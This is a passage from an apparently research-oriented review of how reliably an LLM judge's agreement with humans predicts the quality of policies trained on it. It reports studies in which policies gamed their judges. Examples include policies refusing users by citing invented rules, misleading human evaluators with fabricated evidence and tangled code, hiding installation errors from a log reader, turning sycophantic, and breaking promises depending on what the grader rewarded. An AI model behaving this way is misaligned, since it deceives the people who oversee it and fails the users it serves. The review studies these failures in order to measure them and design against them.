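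| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | What happened to the policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | similar reversal |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising to a very high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising to a very high level |
| 4B, reasoning, not taught by imitation | 85.1 | similar reversal |
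| 8B, reasoning, not taught by imitation | 86.0 | similar reversal |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | better than with brief reasoning, worse than with full reasoning |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | more severe reversal |

Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The two judges "not taught by imitation" were trained only with reinforcement learning.

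A developer choosing by agreement would have picked the 14B judge with rubrics, but the policies trained with it got worse. The 4B reasoning judge agreed less with the gold judge than either 14B judge did, yet the gold judge rated the policies trained with it far higher. Agreement does correctly rank the three 8B judges that differ mainly in reasoning length by how good their policies are, so pooling different kinds of judges would be misleading here too.

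However, the high scores came from policies that had learned to deceive the gold judge. The best-studied one, the Llama 3.1 8B policy, consistently refused requests by citing invented rules in the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, so it also failed users who wanted an answer. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but could not counter the strategy.

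Higher accuracy didn't prevent this. In a version of the experiment where judges compared two answers, the reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice 94.8% of the time. The policy trained on it still learned to manipulate judges, and it ranked second to OpenAI's o3 in the published comparison on a public benchmark.

The gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere around steps 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned a strategy that worked. A developer who inspected outputs at step 500 might have found nothing alarming.

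### Weak and strong verifiers of rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) compared two judges that mark answers against a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. They used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three frontier models from different companies served as the reference.

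Before training, each judge's agreement with the panel was measured on the starting policy's own answers. When a judge began to credit a criterion during training, that new credit was counted if all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge and subject | Agreement before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|---|
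| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Here, choosing the judge with higher agreement would have selected the better one in both subjects. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, confirm the result. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, whereas the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The conditions made agreement more likely to predict the better judge, because the gap between the judges was large and agreement was measured on the policy's own answers, with the same kind of prompts and rubrics as in training.

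Agreement was less useful for predicting how many of the judge's errors the policy would find during training. The panel unanimously rejected 15–28% of new credits, more than the roughly 8% a developer might expect from "92% agreement". Training teaches the policy to earn credits it didn't have before, and the judge's mistakes are an easy way to do that.

Most of the judges' errors were of familiar kinds, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Careful testing before training could therefore have found the kinds of errors that training amplified.

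Even a perfect verifier can't correct a rubric that omits something important. Strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Agreement on rubric items could not have predicted this, because it measures only whether the judge applies the rubric correctly.

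### Models that judge their own answers

Some developers train a model on its own judgments of its answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The model judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, which Zhou used only to check the results. Zhou also stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low.

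Two rounds of training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate, so the problem came from the judge's verdicts.

Checking the judge's agreement with the answer key on these answers would have revealed the danger. The judge initially accepted 96% of correct answers but also 65% of wrong ones. Only 21% of the answers were correct, so it agreed with the key 48% of the time, while a judge that rejected everything would have agreed 79% of the time.

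The same error rates could produce high agreement on a test set with more correct answers. When Zhou let the model reason first, it answered about 84% of a related set of problems correctly. On a test set with that share of correct answers, a judge with the same error rates would agree with the answer key 86% of the time, because there would be few wrong answers to accept. A developer should therefore ask for the false-acceptance rate as well as agreement, especially if training will use harder problems than the test set.

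Zhou also shows that the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right can gain little from having wrong answers accepted. With reasoning allowed, the gap after training was only 9 points, even though the judge was by then accepting 54% of wrong answers.

The outcome of training also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, another open-weight model, as both policy and judge. In three runs the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no real improvement in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. All five runs began with the same model and judge, so no measurement taken before training could have shown which runs would go wrong.

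Adding more judges gave little protection. After training, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only when all three agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained directly on the panel's verdicts, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in the training also accepted more of them, rising from 56% to 85%. So judges from different companies can all be wrong about the same answers, and a gold judge may miss the same errors as the training judge.

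Making the judge write its own answer before it assessed the policy's cut false acceptance to about 1%, compared with 72% when the instructions only told the judge to work the problem out again. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it helped larger judges and slightly hurt the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The programming tests involved no training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and choose the one it judged best. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Best-of-N can therefore also raise a judge's acceptance rate far more than the true pass rate, even though its results correlated highly with judge accuracy in other experiments.

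### Starting accuracy and later damage

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a judge's accuracy before training predicts later damage. Wang trained two small policies on grade-school mathematics, using eight judges in twelve combinations. Wang measured each judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers at the start of training, using AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The next table shows the seven judges used with the smaller policy, which initially solved 33% of held-out problems.

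| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted: start, then late in training | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28%, 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27%, 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45%, 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43%, 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45%, 99% | 9% |

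These figures give a rank correlation of 0.93 between the judge's starting AUC and the policy's final accuracy. For the larger policy, which had five judges, the two rankings match exactly. The match is closer than in any of the earlier training studies, perhaps because Wang measured the judges on the policy's own answers and the task had one clear definition of quality.

AUC predicted how much harm the judge did, but not how much it helped. Averaged over repeated runs, no combination improved held-out accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Training on correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so it had room to improve. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when trained on correct answers.

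Wang's own analysis is more cautious, because the twelve combinations share judges and policies. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between AUC and how far false acceptance eventually rose was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). AUC correlated more weakly with when the rise began (0.51, interval −0.18 to 0.92). To find a better predictor, Wang compared eight candidates and tested the best one on three new judges, but the result was inconclusive.

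### Debate with a weaker judge

Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with much more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

When the policy trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its true accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept increasing. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily during training. The policy had learned to include text meant to influence the judge, and the judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

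In the debate version, a second copy of the policy criticises each solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is higher when the judge rejects the solution, so training pushes it to find mistakes. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak, and the judge's correlation with the truth remained stable for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, and debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the plain judge.

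Both versions used the same judge model, so its agreement figure on solutions alone would have been the same. That figure could not have predicted that one run would decline and the other would not. A developer would have to test the judge within the training procedure, including the critic, and even then the result would describe only the start of training.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge's accuracy declines may matter more than how accurate it is at the start. In another comparison, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and they gave the policy a chance to reply to the critic. This judge started out less accurate than the standard judge in an ordinary debate, but its accuracy declined at a similar rate and the policy did nearly as well.

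A similar problem arose in debate training when the critic had no word limit. It learned to win with long criticisms that persuaded the judge, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in the training prevents it. The paper's evidence that debate helps comes only from mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer.

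### Stronger judges and shorter runs

Stronger judges delay or reduce the reversal. Among Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges, which ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones generally led to higher peaks and later declines. Mahmoud and colleagues saw no decline with gpt-oss-120b over five passes through the training data. Stronger judges also usually agree more with humans, so a developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement will often get the one that delays the reversal longest.

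Training on even a weak judge can improve a policy at first. The policy DeepMind trained on the plain judge started slightly below 67% accuracy, so it gained about 6 points before it declined. GPT-4o-mini's medical policy still had three-quarters of its HealthBench improvement at step 450, when the judge's errors were at their worst. For many developers, training on an imperfect judge and stopping early will be better than not training at all.

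How soon the trouble appears varies a lot, though. In Wang's runs with the weakest judges, false acceptance had risen substantially within 20 steps, with no useful period first. With Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, the trouble became obvious only after hundreds of steps.

Developers can't use the training judge's own score to decide when to stop training, because it usually keeps rising. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or very near the last checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that is cheaper than a panel of frontier models. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run,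 this signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

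## When human agreement is itself a stand-in

A judge that matched every human label would train a policy to do whatever the labellers rate highly, even where they are wrong. How much this matters depends on whether human approval is the goal of alignment or only a sign of it.

### Approval as the goal and approval as evidence

If a model is aligned when it does what informed people approve of, then human labels measure the right thing, but with errors, because labellers hurry or lack information. To test alignment in this sense, a researcher should ask well-informed people to compare the trained policies and give them enough time to check the answers.

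If approval is only evidence of alignment, a policy can win approval and still be wrong, harmful, or well behaved only while someone is checking. The true endpoint must then be independent of approval, such as whether code works, how often the policy breaks a rule, or how users fare months later. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that optimising for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests.

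How much an experiment counts therefore depends on whether human approval is the goal or only evidence that the goal has been met. Frick and colleagues had website visitors vote on nine trained policies. Those votes roughly measure the true endpoint if approval is the goal. Otherwise, they are another surrogate, and a judge's agreement with them is two steps removed from the endpoint.

Two good links can make a poor chain. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of a with human approval, and approval has a correlation of b with true quality. The correlation between the judge's scores and quality can then lie anywhere in this range:

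ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Let a be the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and b the correlation between human ratings and quality. If a and b are both 0.7, the correlation between the judge's scores and quality can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so the scores could be unrelated to quality. If both are 0.9, that correlation is at least 0.62. If the judge matches people perfectly, a is 1 and the correlation equals b, so the judge is exactly as good a guide to quality as people are.

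### Evaluators who became less accurate after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. They used PPO to train two policies, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

The researchers then hired people to check the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

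| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

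The policies' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that evaluators wrote.

The reward for programs would have passed an ordinary agreement check. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward matched the evaluators closely because both relied on simple tests, and the policy learned to exploit that weakness. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

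Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later inspected the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The reward models never saw the passage, and the policy saw only its opening, which didn't contain enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. The training code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

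In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that cutting text is common in reinforcement learning, and that they withheld the passage to imitate labellers with no time to read it. That defence is reasonable for a study of poorly informed labellers, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice. The question-answering figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much a well-run training process would mislead people. The programming result is more secure, because even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of it.

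### People who see only part of what the model did

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses mathematically how training behaves when labellers can't see everything. In its model, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever attempt seems better under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns how good each attempt looks to the person, so the policy that scores highest is the one that looks best to them.

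One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software while the person sees only a log. The assistant can install a package normally, in which case any error appears in the log, or add a command that hides errors. Suppose that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0 (these values are invented). When the log has no message about the package, the person thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try. A silent log therefore looks worth 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. If half of all installations succeed, the averages are:

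| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this person's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors, because showing errors would look better to the person only if they thought that more than five in six silent logs hid a failure. A judge that reproduced all of the person's choices would have 100% agreement and still train the assistant to hide errors.

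Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for when a policy looks better while people overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value so that people don't underestimate it. For example, an assistant might print long logs that nobody wants because the person would otherwise suspect it of skipping a step. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees, and it doesn't establish how common or severe the faults are in practice.

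### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

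The update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI reported no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so the cause is less certain than the failure of the tests.

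The A/B test measured real users' approval of the trained model, so a faulty judge can't explain why the test missed the problem. Someone who regards approval as the goal could answer that these users weren't well informed, and that the expert testers came closer to informed approval. Someone who regards approval as evidence of alignment would say that OpenAI needed a direct test for sycophancy.

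Other experiments suggest that people can approve of answers that harm them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who collected only the quality ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model.

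### How training amplifies a small preference

Training can produce flattery even if labellers like it only a little. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preference data. They calculated how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that labellers generally reward flattery.

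Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation can turn labellers' slight preference into a model's strong habit. Suppose, as an invented example, that labellers prefer an answer that endorses the user's mistake to one that corrects it 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that reproduces this preference, and gives all endorsements one score and all corrections another, will score endorsements 0.2 points higher. At the optimum of the usual training objective, this gap multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the starting model endorses the mistake 20% of the time, the trained model will do so 65% of the time with β = 0.1, and 93% with β = 0.05.

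Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They had the models score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment used questions with known answers, so it may not represent the personal conversations that worried OpenAI.

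### Models that follow the grader

Even labels that reward only good behaviour don't determine why a model behaves well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

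They tested checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to complete the task.

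| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set users against the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

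Agreement scores can't reveal this tendency because they compare verdicts on outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one can write the same outputs. Any judge or human labeller would score those outputs the same, so even a judge that agreed perfectly with humans would have nothing to penalise. The two models behave differently only when their beliefs about the grader change, or when they think nobody is grading them. Here, an informed labeller would have to know why the model wrote an answer as well as what it wrote.

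This is strong evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but it comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was small and uncertain. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Graders in capabilities training often check code by running tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges chosen for their agreement with people.

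### Whose labels count

Measuring a judge's agreement with humans also assumes that humans agree with each other. Suppose 60% of people prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another. The majority label is the same as it would be if everyone preferred the first style, and a judge that always matches it has perfect agreement. A policy trained hard enough on that judge will always use the majority's style. The agreement figure is the same whether the 40% are different people each time or always the same people, perhaps because they share a language or religion. In the first case, everyone gets the style they prefer more often than not, but in the second, the minority never does.

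A reward model trained on individual votes keeps some of this information, because a 60–40 split produces a score gap of only 0.4. But without a KL penalty, even a small gap pushes the policy toward the majority's style every time. OpenAI acknowledged the underlying problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, writing that one default can't capture every preference of 500 million weekly users.

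The choice of labellers can even reverse which answers are preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's labellers, who came from five countries, favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different conversations and instructions, so their backgrounds may not explain the contrast. Still, a judge could agree well with one group and badly with the other, and a developer has to decide whose approval counts.

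Some developers use several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
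|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two rubrics as subjective. On these, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but agreed with people much less. Judges therefore seem to share standards that people don't, and averaging more judges moves the result toward those standards. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which has verifiable requirements.

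The way researchers compare judges with people can hide the gap. The average of three people is an easier target than one person. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with that average, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which is higher than the correlation between two people.

The gap between the judges and the human ratings doesn't by itself prove that the judges are wrong. People might share mistakes too, especially about hallucinations, where an answer's claims are either true or false. Judges should move toward the human ratings on all three rubrics if the goal is human approval, but if approval is only evidence of a good answer, someone should check the disputed claims first.

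### Better-informed labellers

Many of these failures involved people who lacked time or information, so an obvious remedy is to give labellers more of both. The best evidence for this comes from Chandna and colleagues, who reran one of the question-answering experiments. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and let the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the information again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the information made most of the difference. But they reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

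Developers could also account for what labellers can't see. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that models the person's beliefs about hidden events. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the modified version found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing what each labeller believes, which is unrealistic for complex tasks. Even with that knowledge, labels may not contain enough information about what the person wants. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so comparing logs can't reveal how much the person objects to that command.

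Another option is to give human evaluators AI assistance. A trained critic helped a weaker judge in the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, but that judge was a language model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues list critiques, generated tests and breaking tasks into smaller parts as ways to help people evaluate. They note that few studies have checked whether such help works on the subtle, misleading errors that training tends to produce.

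More information about an answer won't expose a reward-seeking model whose answers are all good, or settle disagreements between people who are already well informed. After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would measure sycophancy directly by adding tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, whose approval is better informed, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when users in an A/B test like the model.

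## Deciding how far to trust an agreement figure

Measuring the outcome itself, as OpenAI decided to do for sycophancy, is the safest choice, but a developer with ten candidate judges would have to train ten policies to do it. The alternative is to learn from past training runs when an agreement figure is enough. Schultzberg works out a rule of this kind for companies that want to release some product changes without first testing them on users. Adapted to judges, the procedure has eight steps:

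1. Name the true endpoint.
2. Fix the kinds of judge change, policy and training run that the rule will cover.
3. Measure each judge's agreement with people on the policy's own answers.
4. Collect pairs of training runs that differ only in the judge.
5. Correct the results for measurement noise.
6. Set a limit on the risk of choosing a worse judge.
7. Accept, reject or fully test each new judge.
8. Keep testing a random share of the judges accepted without a full test.

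### The endpoint and the scope of the rule

A developer should choose an outcome measure on which a bad result would stop the release. Human comparisons are the most relevant measure of quality, and counts of misbehaviour are the most relevant for safety, but a gold judge is practical for scoring every run. Anyone who cares about both helpfulness and harmful answers needs a separate rule for each.

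The usual sign of a poor endpoint is complaints about behaviour that nobody measured. When the endpoint is a gold judge, the warning sign is that people prefer one policy and the judge scores another higher. In Schultzberg's example, the better policy scores 0.25 points lower. If the developer knows only that the gold judge's error rates differ by at most three points between the policies, the true change could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Human labels on answers from both policies would narrow that range.

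The scope can be narrow, such as new prompts for one judge model that is used to train policies of one size for 500 steps. A narrow scope makes a stable relationship between agreement and quality more likely, but leaves few past cases to learn from. A wide scope provides more cases but is more likely to pool judges that behave differently. The developer should choose the scope before looking at the results. The scope should include training length because a judge that works well for 200 steps may fail by step 1,000.

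The developer can check the scope by fitting the rule to most of the past cases and predicting the rest. If the predictions are consistently too high, or too spread out, the cases probably don't belong together. This check can miss a hidden subgroup. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes came from a group with a weaker link between surrogate and outcome. The estimate of trial-level R² was accurate, but 26% of the accepted changes were not improvements, above the 10% limit.

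### Labels and training runs

For the third step, a fixed public test set takes the least work and allows comparison with other people's judges. Answers from the starting policy are closer to those the judge will score in training, and answers from late in an earlier run are closer still. The evidence for testing on the policy's own answers is mixed. Such tests predicted the damage very well in Wang's experiments but made little difference in those by Wen and colleagues. A sensible compromise is to label some answers from the starting policy and some from the end of an earlier run. If agreement is much lower on the late answers, or the judge accepts many more bad ones, the figure from the early answers is a poor guide to a long run. Reward variance can be measured on the same answers without labels.

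In the fourth step, the two runs in a pair should share a starting model, prompts, algorithm and length. Some judges should each be used to train several policies with different random seeds, to measure how much results vary by chance. Reusing old runs requires no new training, but most developers trained only on judges that had passed some earlier check. Schultzberg gives a statistical correction for this selection, which works only if someone recorded the earlier cut-off. Developers can also train on a few judges that failed the check. Those runs will probably produce poor policies, but they show what happens when agreement is low.

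The fifth step is to correct trial-level R² for noise. A developer can check whether the correction is stable by resampling the past cases and repeating the calculation. If the corrected variances are often negative, or the correlation exceeds 1, the data are too noisy for the correction, and the developer needs more labels or seeds.

### The surrogate threshold effect

Schultzberg calculates the surrogate threshold effect (the smallest effect that predicts a benefit) by assuming that the true effects on the surrogate and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution:

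threshold = m + (z√v − n) × A / C

- m and n are the average effects of past changes on the surrogate and on the outcome.
- A is the variance of the true effects on the surrogate, plus the error variance of the new measurement.
- C is the covariance between the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome.
- v is the variance in the outcome that remains after using the surrogate to predict it. It equals the variance of the effects on the outcome minus C²/A.
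- z depends on the error limit, and is 1.28 for a limit of 10%.

A change that measures x on the surrogate has an expected effect of n + (C/A)(x − m) on the outcome, with a standard deviation of √v. The risk that the true effect is zero or negative falls to 10% when the expected effect is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Setting the expected effect equal to 1.28√v and solving for x gives the formula for the threshold.

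In the customer-support example, past changes raised the offline score by an average of 0.5 points, with a variance of 4, and the error variance is 1, so A = 5. The effects on users averaged 0.05 points, with a variance of 0.09. If R² is 0.6, then C = √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.4648, and v = 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468, so √v = 0.2163. Therefore:

accept above 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.2163 − 0.05) × 5/0.4648 = +2.94 points

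reject below 0.5 + (−1.28 × 0.2163 − 0.05) × 5/0.4648 = −3.02 points

The company fully tests every change that falls between these values. Without testing, it accepts 14% of changes and rejects 6%, so it still has to test the other 80%. Of the changes accepted right at the acceptance threshold, 10% would fail to help users. Most accepted changes lie above the threshold, so the average failure rate across all accepted changes is only 5%.

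The next table shows how the thresholds depend on R² and the error limit.

| R² | Error limit | Accept above | Accepted untested | Rejected untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 3.79 | 7% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 2.94 | 14% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.92 | 26% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.85 | 27% | 16% |

When the surrogate is weak, the threshold becomes unreachable. In the Upworthy data, the surrogate explained about 2% of the outcome, and the threshold was a gain of 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100. Every headline would therefore have needed a real test, which is the right result for a surrogate that weak.

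The error limit in the sixth step depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A limit of 20% might be fine for a research model that nobody will use, but a judge for a widely used product should have a limit of 5% or less. The limits for accepting and rejecting can differ, because wrongly rejecting a judge only loses an improvement. The rule counts a slightly worse policy and a dangerous one as the same error. To allow for this, a developer can require a minimum gain in quality and add it to z√v in the formula. If no realistic judge can reach the threshold, it is better to train the policies than to loosen the limit until a judge passes, which would defeat the limit's purpose.

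### What the rule would look like for judges

The numbers here are illustrative, because the existing training studies are too small to supply real ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each point of agreement corresponds to 0.8 points of policy quality on average, and that results vary around that line with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that candidate judges differ from the current one by 0 points of agreement on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

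If the developer knew each judge's agreement exactly, the threshold at a 10% limit would be a gain of 4.8 points. If the developer instead tests both judges on the same 500 labelled pairs, and the judges give different verdicts on a fifth of them, the measured gain has a standard error of 2 points and the threshold rises to 6.2. With 2,000 pairs it would be 5.2. So if the current judge agrees with people 70% of the time, a new judge tested on 500 pairs would need to reach about 76% for the developer to accept it without a training run. About one candidate in eight would pass, one in eight would be bad enough to reject, and the rest would need a full training run.

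Many real choices involve smaller differences. Lee and colleagues compared two labelling prompts that were 1.9 points apart in agreement. Under this rule, a developer would have to train a policy for each prompt, as Lee and colleagues did.

### How many past cases the rule needs

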